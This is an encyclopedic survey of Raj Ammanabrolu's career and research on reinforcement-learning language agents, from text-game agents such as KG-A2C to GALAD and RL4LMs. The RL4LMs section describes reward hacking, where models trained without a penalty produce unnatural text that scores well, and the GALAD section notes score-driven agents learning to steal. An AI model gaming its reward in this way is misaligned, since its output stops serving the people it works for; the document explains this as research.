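# Raj Ammanabrolu: career and research, from text games to training language agents

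## Career, collaborators and honors

Prithviraj (Raj) Ammanabrolu is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego. He works on language agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by reading and producing language, and he trains them mostly with reinforcement learning. He earned his PhD at the Georgia Institute of Technology under Mark Riedl, with a dissertation on agents that learn language by playing text games. He then worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, before moving to San Diego. He has also held industry posts at MosaicML, Databricks and NVIDIA alongside his professorship.

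### Basic concepts

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act and rewarding the results. Developers can also train a system by showing it correct answers to copy, but only where someone can write those answers down. RL requires only a way to score outcomes. The system, which researchers call the agent, follows a policy, a rule that selects its next action based on what it has observed so far. In Ammanabrolu's work, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to make actions that led to a high reward more likely.

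A text game is a simulated world described in words, which a person or program plays by typing commands. Ammanabrolu's papers also use the term "interactive narrative". The best-known example is Zork, from the late 1970s. A game might open with "You are in a kitchen. A lamp stands on the table. Stairs lead down into the dark." The player types "take lamp", and the game prints "Taken." If the player then types "go down", the game may display a message that it is too dark to see. A player who types "light lamp" first will see a chest in the cellar, and opening it might earn ten points.

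Even this small example is hard for an RL agent. The ten points are a sparse reward, one that comes rarely and often only at the end of a task. The agent must take the lamp and light it to get the points, but it earns nothing for either step, and when the points arrive it has to work out which of its earlier commands mattered. A designer could make the reward dense by giving a point at each useful step, but someone would have to decide in advance which steps are useful. The game also describes only the room the player is in, so once the agent is in the cellar, it can no longer see the description of the kitchen and needs some form of memory to find its way back.

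The action space, the set of all actions an agent could take at a given moment, is another difficulty. The Atari video games that RL researchers have long used to test agents accept at most 18 combinations of joystick and button. A text game with a 1,000-word vocabulary and three-word commands accepts one billion strings (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), nearly all of them nonsense. An agent that tries strings at random will almost never light the lamp, so it will almost never get a reward to learn from.

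A program that plays a text game is a simple language agent. A programming assistant that reads an error message, edits a file and runs the program again works in the same loop, but acts on a computer instead of a game world. Ammanabrolu started with games because of his view of how language is learned. In *Language Learning in Interactive Environments*, a talk from the last year of his doctorate, he contrasted learning to talk by reading other people's talk with a more direct route, asking "why not just try talking?" He argued that people ground what they say in their present surroundings and in commonsense knowledge from experience, and that a learning agent needs some equivalent of both. Four months before Ammanabrolu's defense, *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) set out a research roadmap on that basis.

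### Doctorate at Georgia Tech

Riedl's research covers story understanding and generation, computational creativity and the safe behavior of virtual agents. Ammanabrolu was working with him by 2017. The reference list of the Wordplay workshop (2022) includes *Improvisational Storytelling Agents*, a 2017 paper by Lara Martin, Ammanabrolu, Riedl and nine others. Riedl's entry on Academic Tree, a user-edited site, dates Ammanabrolu's graduate study under him to 2018–2021. The 2018 date may mark formal enrollment in the doctorate, or it may be a year late. UC San Diego's biographies of Ammanabrolu list no degrees before his PhD.

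He presented his thesis proposal, *Language Learning in Interactive Environments* (2020), online on 27 March 2020. Georgia Tech announced the defense of his dissertation, also titled *Language Learning in Interactive Environments* (2021), for 14 July 2021. Riedl chaired the committee, which included two other Georgia Tech computer scientists, Charles Isbell and Devi Parikh, as well as Matthew Hausknecht of Microsoft Research and Jason Weston of Facebook AI Research and New York University. Weston joined between the proposal and the defense.

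Both outside members had published with the candidate. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu, Marc-Alexandre Côté and Xingdi Yuan wrote *Interactive Fiction Games: A Colossal Adventure* (2019), about using text games to test RL agents. In *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (2021), Ammanabrolu, Jack Urbanek, Margaret Li, Arthur Szlam, Tim Rocktäschel and Weston, the senior author, trained characters in a fantasy text game to both speak and act in pursuit of their own motives. Joint papers like these often come out of internships, and Ammanabrolu may have spent time at both companies, but neither Georgia Tech's notices nor UC San Diego's biographies mention this.

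Riedl was his most frequent co-author in these years. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on language technology, lists six papers by the two of them from 2019 to 2022, most with Georgia Tech students. Some are about agents that play text games, and the others are about programs that create games or stories. Martin and several others joined them on *Guided Neural Language Generation for Automated Storytelling* (2019), which was about turning an abstract list of plot events into readable sentences while preserving the events. William Broniec, Alex Mueller and Jeremy Paul worked with them on generating quests for text games. They and Wai Man Si trained a model to continue stories from transcripts of the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, and found that information about the characters' relationships made the continuations more accurate. Renee Jia wrote a 2022 paper with them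 on generating new game worlds and quests of rising difficulty, so that an agent could practice on easy ones first.

### The Allen Institute for AI

After his doctorate, Ammanabrolu joined Mosaic, a research team at the Allen Institute for AI led by the computer scientist Yejin Choi. There he worked on reinforcement learning for language models, including the library RL4LMs, and on agents that respect social norms. He co-authored the norms project with Choi, Liwei Jiang, Maarten Sap and Hannaneh Hajishirzi.

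UC San Diego has described Ammanabrolu's position from this period in two ways. Its news release *Eleven new faculty join the Jacobs School faculty in fall 2024* (2024) lists him as previously a postdoctoral researcher at "Mosaic and Allen Institute for AI", while its brochure *2024 New Faculty* (2024) lists him as a former research scientist at "MosaicML and Allen Institute for AI". Mosaic and MosaicML are unrelated, but Ammanabrolu worked for both. MosaicML was a startup that Databricks, a data and AI company, bought in 2023. The biography for a Stanford talk, *Interactive and Grounded Language Learning* (2024), describes him as a research scientist at Databricks, by way of MosaicML, and a former "researcher" at the Allen Institute. Most probably, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute and a research scientist at the company, and the brochure combined the two. None of these descriptions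 comes from the Allen Institute.

His co-authors from these years worked on a wider range of problems than the text games of his doctorate:

- Ximing Lu led a group of 17, Choi and Ammanabrolu among them, that wrote *Inference-Time Policy Adapters* (2023). They used RL to train a small model that steers the output of a much larger one, so that a user can adapt the large model without retraining it. Another of the authors, Lianhui Qin, joined the UC San Diego faculty in the same 2024 group as Ammanabrolu.
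- Pei Zhou, Choi, Chris Callison-Burch and others worked with him on Dungeons and Dragons, where one player, the Dungeon Master, guides the rest. They rewarded a model for hints that a second model predicted the players would follow. The resulting hints were three times as likely to achieve their purpose as those of an ordinary text generator.
- Zeqiu Wu, Hajishirzi, Mari Ostendorf and others built a dataset of 805 human conversations with him, in which one person searches Wikipedia on behalf of another and may ask for clarification instead of answering at once.
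- Ruoyao Wang, Peter Jansen and Côté created *ScienceWorld* (2022) with him, a text game in which an agent has to carry out experiments from the elementary school science curriculum.

ScienceWorld bears most directly on the view that had led him to text games. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with 1.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which had practiced in the game for 100,000 steps, did better than a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from fixed text, including expert demonstrations. The result covers only models from 2022 in one simulated world and does not show how later, far larger models would do, but at the time it was direct evidence that practice could make up for a very large difference in size. In a 2023 paper, the same four researchers gave agents simple tools for tasks such as arithmetic and navigation, and performance on four text-game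 benchmarks rose by an average of 22%.

### UC San Diego and industry posts

Ammanabrolu probably moved to San Diego in the autumn of 2023 and formally took up his appointment at UC San Diego the next year. The university dates his arrival to 2024 in both its release on that autumn's new faculty and his faculty profile, *Prithviraj "Raj" Ammanabrolu*. In October 2024, it reported in *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE to Collaborate with Academia, Industry* that he had been in the city for roughly a year. His research group is the PEARLS Lab, which stands for Pragmatically Exploring Agents with Reinforced LanguageS and also refers to pearl tea. The lab announced on 3 November 2023 that it was recruiting PhD students. American departments choose doctoral students many months before they arrive, so a professor starting in 2024 would have good reason to advertise then.

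At the PEARLS Lab, he studies how agents can learn from human feedback and from the effects of their own actions. He co-wrote the paper on TALES (2025), a suite of text-adventure environments, with Christopher Zhang Cui, Yuan, Zhang Xiao and Côté. Côté had by then been writing papers with him for six years, across all three of his academic posts. Ammanabrolu also worked with Nikita Haduong, Noah A. Smith and two others on a tool that generates cooperative tasks as a tower defense game, in which a team places defenses against waves of attackers. The group tested the tool with teams of three and four people, whereas most earlier data on such teamwork came from pairs.

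Ammanabrolu continued to work in industry while a professor. In autumn 2024 he was a part-time researcher at MosaicML, by then part of Databricks. UC San Diego reported that he led an effort there to scale up RL from human feedback (RLHF) for business uses. In RLHF the reward comes from people's judgments, usually through a separate reward model trained to predict how people would score an output. In June 2025 he said he had left Databricks after helping its RL team grow from fewer than 4 people to more than 20.

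By November 2025 he was at NVIDIA as well as UC San Diego, according to the organizers' page of the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Wordplay* (2025). The event's website lists one organizer at "MosaicML & University of California, San Diego", presumably an outdated entry for Ammanabrolu. UC San Diego still listed him as an assistant professor in April 2026. The NVIDIA affiliation comes from the November 2025 listing, so it is less certain that he still holds that post in late 2026.

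### Wordplay

Ammanabrolu has helped run Wordplay, a series of academic workshops on text games and other interactive stories, since he was a doctoral student. More than a hundred people attended the first workshop, held in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ammanabrolu, Hausknecht and colleagues' *Wordplay* lists him first among the nine organizers of the second, held in December 2020. Riedl, Hausknecht and Weston, who would sit on his five-person dissertation committee the following summer, were also organizers, as were Côté and Yuan. He edited the proceedings of the 2022 workshop with Côté and Yuan.

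The organizers of the 2022 workshop argued that RL research had benefited greatly from shared test environments, such as the Atari games and simulated 3D houses, and that purely language-based tasks had lacked anything similar. Text games could fill the gap because players must understand language, use common sense and plan at the same time, and because an early choice can decide how a game ends. The organizers also wanted to bring together people who rarely attended the same meetings. The 2020 program included talks on story generation and on annotating laboratory protocols through a text game, and one by Nick Walton on AI-powered games.

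The fourth edition took place in Bangkok in 2024. Laetitia Teodorescu's call for papers (2024) lists UC San Diego first among the host institutions and agents built on large language models as a separate topic, which they were not two years earlier. The fifth edition, in Suzhou, China, on 9 November 2025, included a competition, organized with Sony, on dialogue for game characters. Ammanabrolu was one of its eight organizers, along with Côté, Yuan, Martin and Ruiyi Wang of UC San Diego.

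### Honors

The public record of honors is thin. UC San Diego mentions no prize, fellowship or endowed chair in Ammanabrolu's faculty profile, its 2024 hiring announcements or its article on his arrival. These texts are short, and short university biographies often omit awards, so this is only weak evidence that he has none. The ACL Anthology lists where his papers appeared but no best-paper awards or similar distinctions for them, and any such distinction would usually belong to a team. He was invited to speak in Stanford's natural language processing seminar on 7 November 2024, which is a sign of professional standing but not an award.

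## The Georgia Tech dissertation: learning language by playing text games

In his dissertation, Ammanabrolu hypothesizes that an agent learns to use language better by acting in a world than by learning from fixed text. A program trained only on documents learns which words tend to follow others, but what it writes has no consequences. In a text game, a command either changes the world or fails, and the agent can learn from the difference. He built agents to pursue this idea from 2018 to 2022, before large language models became the usual basis for language agents, and their scores reflect the methods of that time.

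Ammanabrolu and Riedl made the fullest case for text games in their 2021 roadmap. Text games leave out camera images and motor control, so researchers can study language and planning without also having to handle vision and movement. Game writers had also already created large and varied worlds, from cooking in a home kitchen to horror mysteries, that researchers could use as tests. The PEARLS Lab still gives much the same reasons for working with text games.

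The abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu* (2021) divides the work into playing text games and creating them. To play, an agent must remember a world it sees only in part, acquire the common sense that game writers take for granted (such as that a sword can kill a troll), and explore a huge number of possible commands while rewards are rare. Ammanabrolu used knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked triples such as "lamp, is in, kitchen", to address all three problems and to create games.

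### The number of possible commands

In *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced Jericho, software that connects learning agents to text games written by people. They estimated that an agent composing four-word commands from a 700-word vocabulary has 700⁴, or 240 billion, possible commands at every turn. Perhaps 100 million of these would be grammatical, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the game. Zork1, the first part of Zork, recognizes 697 words and requires commands of up to five words, which gives 697⁵, or about 164 trillion, possibilities (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, 2020).

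Jericho reduces the number with templates, command patterns taken from the game's own program, such as "put __ in __". The agent picks a template and fills in the blanks. Zork1 has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, so the total falls to 237 × 697 × 697, or about 115 million. Earlier agents had chosen among far fewer commands, a few hundred at most.

Jericho can also list the valid actions, which are the commands that would change the game at that moment. It tries each candidate, checks whether the game's internal record of objects has changed, and restores the saved position. Hausknecht and colleagues tested two learning agents that relied on this list. DRRN chose its commands from the list, while TDQN built commands by filling in templates and used the list only as a guide during training. Averaged over the test games, DRRN earned 10.7% of the available points and TDQN 6.1%, compared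 with 1.8% for an agent that picked simple commands at random.

### Building a map from text: KG-DQN

Ammanabrolu's first agent of this kind, KG-DQN, played simpler games that a computer had generated. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018), in *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a knowledge graph with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After every command, the agent goes through four steps:

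1. It extracts triples from the game's reply. A general-purpose program finds most of them, and a few handwritten rules add what it tends to miss, such as exits and the direction from one room to the next.
2. It updates the graph. One node, "you", stands for the player. The agent deletes the links from this node after each action, except those to objects it is carrying. Other facts stay, so the graph gradually becomes a map.
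3. It scores every command the game would accept. A command gets one point for each of its objects that is in the graph, and one more if a path in the graph connects its two objects. The agent keeps only the highest-scoring commands.
4. It estimates the value of each remaining command and usually picks the best. Sometimes it picks at random instead, occasionally from the full list, because step 3 can remove a command that the quest requires.

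Suppose the agent walks east out of a basement and reads, "You've entered a chamber. You can see a bed stand." The text also mentions exits to the north and west. The agent adds "chamber, has, bed stand", "chamber, has, exit to north", "chamber, has, exit to west" and "chamber, east of, basement" to its graph. If it is carrying a key, the graph also contains "you, have, key". The command "put key on bed stand" then gets at least two points and "examine bed stand" gets one. "Put apple in refrigerator" gets none if the agent has never encountered either object, so it is among the first commands to be discarded.

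The test games came from TextWorld, a program that generates household worlds and quests. The small games had 10 rooms, 143 possible commands and quests of five actions. The large ones had 20 rooms, 562 commands and quests of ten actions. The strongest baseline was LSTM-DQN, a network that processed the same text but kept no graph. KG-DQN reached the maximum reward on the small games about 40% sooner. No agent reached the maximum on the large games, but LSTM-DQN took much longer than KG-DQN to reach the same reward.

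Although the graph made learning faster, the two agents played about equally well once trained. KG-DQN needed an average of 73.7 steps to finish the small game and LSTM-DQN needed 72.4, a difference well within chance. KG-DQN learned at about the same speed with or without the discarding step, so Ammanabrolu and Riedl credited the lasting memory for the faster learning. Discarding commands did help the trained agent, which took 131.7 steps to finish without that step.

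Before KG-DQN started to play, Ammanabrolu and Riedl also trained parts of it on walkthroughs of other TextWorld games, in which a perfect player showed the right action for each situation. Without this pretraining, it took 97.3 steps. Even in the first of these experiments, the best results came from combining recorded examples with practice.

In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2019), Ammanabrolu and Riedl tried to give an agent some common sense by starting it with a graph of useful facts and parts of a network trained on another game. The agent learned faster than one that started from nothing, and its policy was better. This worked between games of the same genre, such as horror, where similar objects and dangers recur.

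### Filling templates from the graph: KG-A2C

KG-DQN chose from a ready-made list of commands, which is impractical when there are 115 million possible commands. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht therefore built KG-A2C, which writes each command in stages. One part of the network picks a template, and another fills in the blanks using only words for things in the knowledge graph, a restriction they called the graph mask. A player can rarely do anything with an object it has never seen, so the mask mostly removes useless commands. To cover the exceptions, the agent occasionally allows a random word from outside the graph.

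In the living room of Zork1, for example, the game describes a door, a trophy case, a rug, a sword and a lantern, and the player is carrying a bottle and the water in it. If the graph contained only these seven objects, the template "take __" would allow 7 commands instead of 697, and "put __ in __" would allow 49 instead of 485,809. All 237 templates together would give at most 11,613 commands. The real number grows as the agent explores, because the graph keeps objects from earlier rooms.

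KG-A2C learns by a method called advantage actor-critic. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates V, the reward to expect from the current situation. The advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of the action the agent took. A positive advantage means the action did better than expected, and training makes the agent more likely to choose it again. The agent also learns from Jericho's list of valid actions, which shows the templates and objects that would have worked.

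Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht trained and tested the agent separately on each of 28 games. It scored higher than TDQN on 16, the same on 7 and lower on 5. In five of the seven ties, both agents scored zero. The table compares average scores on six games. The DRRN scores come from Hausknecht and colleagues.

| Game | Maximum | TDQN | DRRN | KG-A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 360 | 169 | 197.8 | 207.9 |
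| Pentari | 70 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 50.7 |
| Library | 30 | 6.3 | 17 | 14.3 |
| Zork1 | 350 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 34 |
| Spellbreaker | 600 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 21.3 |
| Anchorhead | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KG-A2C beat DRRN on ten of the 28 games, lost to it on ten and tied on eight. DRRN had the easier task, because it only had to choose from a list of commands that were sure to work. KG-A2C had to compose its commands from millions of possibilities, so matching DRRN was a real advance, but it did not take agents much further into the games.

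It is also unclear how much the graph contributed. On Zork1, versions of the agent without the graph or the mask eventually reached about the same score, though the version with neither learned slightly more slowly. Over all 28 games, the paper's table shows the full agent ahead of the version without the mask on nine and behind on seven, although its text gives ten and six. The valid-action list mattered far more, since KG-A2C scored nothing without it. Other researchers still built on the agent in *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* (2024), using it as the starting point for agents that carry skills from one task to another.

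### Getting past the grue

For comparison, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people who knew text games but not Zork1 to play it. Half scored about 40 before a troll killed them, three died with between 5 and 15 points, and two reached about 70. KG-A2C's 34 points were not far from a person's typical first attempt, but more training did not raise its score.

One cause was a monster called a grue, which eats players who enter the dark cellar without a light. The game gives no points for picking up the lantern. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) called such places bottlenecks, meaning states that every player must pass through to earn further rewards.

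Ammanabrolu and his coauthors first improved the agent's knowledge graph. Their new agent, Q\*BERT, used a language model to answer fixed questions about each description, such as "What am I carrying?", and turned the answers into triples. It learned faster than KG-A2C but usually reached similar scores. They then added two methods for getting through bottlenecks and called the result MC!Q\*BERT.

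The first addition was a reward for learning something new. The agent got a bonus when it added a link that had never been in its graph before, so it had a reason to explore even where the game gave no points. The total reward at each step was

r = r_game + α · r_new · (r_game + ε) / r_max

where r_game is the reward from the game, r_new the bonus for new links, and r_max the highest possible score. The constant α sets the weight of the bonus, and ε is a small number that keeps the bonus from vanishing when r_game is zero. Scaling the bonus by the game reward stops it from drowning out the points for actual progress.

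The other addition let the agent return to earlier states. If neither the score nor the graph improved for a set number of steps, the agent went back to the most recent state on its best route so far and trained a new policy from there. If that failed, it tried the state before that, and so on. In the cellar, this meant going back to a point where it could still pick up the lantern. When a new policy got past the bottleneck, the agent added it to a chain of policies, each leading from one bottleneck to the next.

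On Zork1, the average of the best scores over five runs rose to 41.6, from 35 for KG-A2C. Ammanabrolu and colleagues reported that this was the first learning agent to get past the grue. Without the bonus for new knowledge, the same agent still went back but reached only 32. It went straight to the kitchen for 10 points and the cellar for 25, skipped a jeweled egg worth 5, and died in the dark. With the bonus, it collected the egg, learned to take the lamp and reached a painting beyond the cellar. On eight of the nine games tested, the full method matched or beat every other agent in the comparison.

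The comparison with KG-A2C is not quite fair, according to the paper's appendix. MC!Q\*BERT assumes the game is deterministic, so that repeating the same commands always leads to the same state. KG-A2C does not need this assumption, which would seldom hold outside a simulator.

### Creating quests and worlds

Ammanabrolu and Riedl worked on generating games as well as playing them, partly because creating a game is a harder test of a network's understanding. A trained network tends to generalize from common cases and memorize rare ones, so finishing a game does not prove that it understands the subject. To create a new game, it must put the steps of a quest in a sensible order, just as a restaurant has to gather ingredients before it can serve cookies, and players will notice if it doesn't.

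The first experiments were about cooking. In *Toward Automated Quest Generation in Text-Adventure Games* (2019), Ammanabrolu, Broniec and colleagues trained two systems on recipes to produce quests. One was a Markov model, which picks each step according to how often it follows the current one, and the other was a neural network. People then judged how creative and coherent the quests were.

*Bringing Stories Alive* (Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presented a system for generating the worlds in which quests take place. The system extracted a partial knowledge graph of places and objects from the plot of an existing story, then filled the gaps with facts typical of the genre. A language model wrote the descriptions from the finished graph, whereas KG-DQN had built its graph from descriptions.

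### Agents that act and speak

The dissertation combines its two halves in LIGHT, a fantasy text game from Facebook's researchers. The game has 663 locations and 1,775 characters, and an agent can talk to other characters as well as give commands. *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) added 7,486 quests written by paid online workers. In one, a dragon wants to recover its stolen egg and punish the knight who took it. A character can reach its goal by acting or by persuading its partner to act.

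The agent switches between a network for commands and a network for speech. It gets a reward for reaching the goal of its quest, and a model trained on human conversations gives it a separate reward for natural speech. In the tests, it had to reach its goal and speak naturally in quests it had never seen.

This experiment is the closest that Ammanabrolu's doctoral work came to a direct test of the dissertation's hypothesis, because the researchers trained the same networks both with RL in the game and by having them copy recorded human play. The best agent met both goals in 30.3% of quests when trained with RL and 14.7% when trained by copying. The paper concludes that RL was better for every version of the agent, but its table shows copying ahead for two of the five. Both of those versions had first been trained on a large amount of text from LIGHT.

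The best agent may also have done better because practice trained it on the same rewards that the test measured, while copying trained it only to reproduce what people had done. An agent that practiced without first training on fixed text met both goals in just 10.3% of quests, so the best result again depended on both text and practice.

Another weakness was that the agents memorized sequences for rare kinds of quest. Most LIGHT quests involve getting an object or hitting or hugging someone. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl used generated games to correct the imbalance in *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021, published at a conference in 2022). Their system picks a character and a likely location, writes a motivation and the actions to fulfill it, then adds the other characters, places and objects the quest requires. About 89% of the resulting quests were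 achievable.

They measured a quest's difficulty by the rarity of its main verb and trained the agent on four sets of quests in turn, each with a larger share of rare verbs than the one before. Its success rate on unseen quests rose from 30.3% to 37.3%. Repeating the rare human-written quests more often gave 34.4%, so new material helped somewhat more than repetition. Worlds assembled at random, where a swamp might lie next to a desert, lowered the rate to 20.7%, which shows that variety helped only when the worlds made sense.

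### Limits

All these agents depended on structure that people had built for them. KG-DQN and KG-A2C used handwritten rules to complete their graphs, and KG-A2C also needed templates and valid-action lists taken from inside each game. The LIGHT agents chose from 22,672 lines that people had written instead of composing their own sentences. These aids made learning feasible, but anyone using the same methods outside a game would need substitutes for them.

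Scores on long games also stayed low. Even the 41.6 points in Zork1 are about 12% of the maximum, and no agent scored any points in Anchorhead, a long horror game. Each agent that played a game from Jericho was trained and tested on that same game, so a good score could reflect a memorized route.

*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) raised a more basic objection. Hausknecht had worked with Ammanabrolu on both Jericho and KG-A2C. The three researchers gradually removed the meaning from the text an agent received, and found that it could still score highly with no meaning left. The agent presumably only had to tell situations apart and remember what had worked in each. The researchers concluded that the usual games and models might be poorly suited to teaching agents to understand text. A high score in a text game is therefore weak evidence that an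 agent has learned language, though the result does not refute the idea that agents can learn language by acting.

A skill that carries over to something other than the game would be better evidence. Ammanabrolu and Riedl pointed to ALFWorld, a project by other researchers in which agents learned household tasks in TextWorld and then performed similar tasks in a simulated 3D house. The agents did better in the visual world because they had learned from text where objects usually are and what they could do with them. This is a real transfer of common sense, but between two versions of the same household tasks. None of the doctoral experiments tested whether practice in games improves an agent's general use of language. ScienceWorld, the elementary-science game that Ammanabrolu later helped create, gave stronger support for learning by practice, but that test also took place inside the game.

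## The Allen Institute years: rewards and social norms for language models

On the Mosaic team at the Allen Institute for AI, Ammanabrolu began to work on the reward itself. Text games come with a score, and most of the agents he built during his doctorate tried to raise it. But a game can award points for theft, and a language model that writes summaries or answers questions has no score until someone designs one. Four papers from 2022 and 2023 address such problems. Their models have at most 11 billion parameters, and the results reflect the methods of that time.

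### GALAD: winning without doing harm

In Zork1, the player earns points by breaking into a house and taking what is inside. An agent that learns only from the score will therefore learn to steal. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured how common such conflicts between reward and morality are. They built a benchmark, a shared test for comparing systems, from 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text games in the 1980s. Computer science students spent six months reading the games' 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant action. Each mark records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of one to three, where theft is a two and murder a three.

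Hendrycks and colleagues then followed expert players' routes through the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard but gives nothing for helping an old man.

The marks were only for grading agents, not training them, because few real environments have someone on hand to judge every action. Agents therefore need another source of moral knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues' agent, CMPS, used a language model trained on ethical judgments. When choosing a command, CMPS lowered the scores of those the model classed as immoral.

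Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the moral judgment before the agent starts to play. Ammanabrolu was the first of the paper's five authors. Their agent, GALAD, gets its norms from Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, such as that killing a bear is wrong. Running so large a model at every turn of a game would take too long, so they passed its judgments on to a much smaller one:

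1. They collected about 687,000 examples of a situation in a text game and a command that suited it. None came from the 25 test games.
2. Delphi estimated the probability that each command was bad in its situation.
3. They trained a model with 117 million parameters to suggest commands by copying the examples, and gave each example a weight proportional to 1 − P(bad).
4. During play, this small model suggests 40 commands per turn. A separate network learns from the game's score which of them to choose.

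Suppose Delphi puts the probability of "bad" at 0.9 for "take jewels" and at 0.1 for "open window". The "open window" example then counts nine times as much as the "take jewels" example. The small model becomes less likely to suggest stealing, though it still can. KG-A2C, the agent from Ammanabrolu's doctorate, narrowed its choices with a graph of known objects, whereas GALAD uses social norms.

The table shows averages over the 25 games. CMPS+ is a version of CMPS that learned to suggest commands from the same examples as GALAD, but without the moral weights.

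| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with Delphi's preference reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD guided by the benchmark's own marks | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues reported that their agent improved task performance by 4% and reduced harmful behavior by 25%, but the two figures have different baselines. The 4% gain, which amounts to 0.14 percentage points, is over CMPS+, the baseline that completed the most. The 25% reduction is in harm per point completed, relative to CMPS, the baseline that did the least harm. Total harm was 15% lower than with CMPS and 42% lower than with CMPS+. The comparison with CMPS+ is more informative because it and the new agent learned from the same examples. Some of the 42%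 reduction may be due to the new agent's use of Delphi, which is much larger than the moral model in CMPS+.

The agent with reversed preferences did more harm than GALAD and completed slightly less, so behaving badly brought no advantage. Subtracting points for bad behavior during play also worked poorly, with harm rising to 1.53 and completion falling to 2.45%. The researchers argue that an agent has trouble learning when its two goals conflict. However, all these agents completed less than 4% of a game on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about the choices an agent would face later in the story.

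Ammanabrolu and colleagues write that Delphi's training data, the games and the added annotations "heavily skew towards Western cultural and social norms". They say that the values the agent learned are not universal and that nobody should use such agents to judge what people do in real life.

They also asked 71 paid workers, 70% of them white and 66% politically liberal, to judge 210 marked situations in context. The workers agreed with the students about whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore ignored severity when they counted harm. Even this simpler count is a rough measure if readers of the same scene disagree with the good-or-bad labels a third of the time.

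### RL4LMs: training the language model itself

In GALAD, RL trained only the small network that chose among suggested commands. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) used RL on the language model that writes the text. Ammanabrolu and Rajkumar Ramamurthy were its joint first authors, and it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

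A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL, each token is an action. GPT-2, one of the models in the experiments, has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, compared with 164 trillion possible commands in Zork1. The reward usually arrives only when the text is complete, and it is an imperfect measure of what people want. A model can learn to write nonsense that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking.

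The usual protection is a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R̂ = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward for the task, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the model before RL. KL measures how much π and π₀ differ in the probabilities they give to the next token, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Ramamurthy and colleagues released a software library, RL4LMs, so that other researchers could train language models this way with any reward. The first version had four RL algorithms and 16 measures that could serve as rewards or tests. Their benchmark, GRUE, which shares its name with the monster in Zork, has seven tasks: continuing a film review in a positive tone, writing a sentence that uses given concepts, summarizing news, describing data from a table, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and making conversation. Each task has several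 measures of quality, because a model that exploits one will often do badly on the others.

They also introduced NLPO, an algorithm that extends the standard one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an actor-critic method, like the one behind KG-A2C, that limits how much the policy can change in a single update. NLPO also limits which tokens the policy may choose, using an older copy of the policy that it refreshes at intervals. At each step, this copy ranks the tokens by probability, and the policy may choose only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

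Suppose a review begins "The acting was", and the copy gives "superb" a probability of 0.5, "good" 0.3 and "fine" 0.12. These add up to 0.92, so the policy must choose one of the three and cannot use any of the nearly 50,000 other tokens. Ramamurthy and colleagues name KG-A2C's graph mask as one of their inspirations, but NLPO bases its permitted words on what the model has already learned.

The table shows results on the film reviews. Sentiment is a classifier's rating of how positive the text is. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower number suggests more natural writing. Supervised training teaches the model to copy examples.

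| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without the penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

RL clearly beat supervised training here, but NLPO was barely ahead of PPO and scored slightly lower on sentiment when both came after supervised training. The last two rows show reward hacking. Without the penalty, sentiment scores jumped and the writing became less natural.

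By automatic measures, RL alone beat supervised training on only two of the seven tasks, the film reviews and conversation, but supervised training followed by RL beat supervised training alone on six. Human raters, who judged five of the tasks, ranked supervised training with NLPO first overall and supervised training alone above either RL algorithm alone. The paper's abstract says that RL is generally better than supervised methods at matching human preferences, but the results support this mainly for RL that follows supervised training. Without supervised training first, the penalty can keep the policy close to a model that is bad at the task. On two of the tasks, such policies learned to repeat parts of their input.

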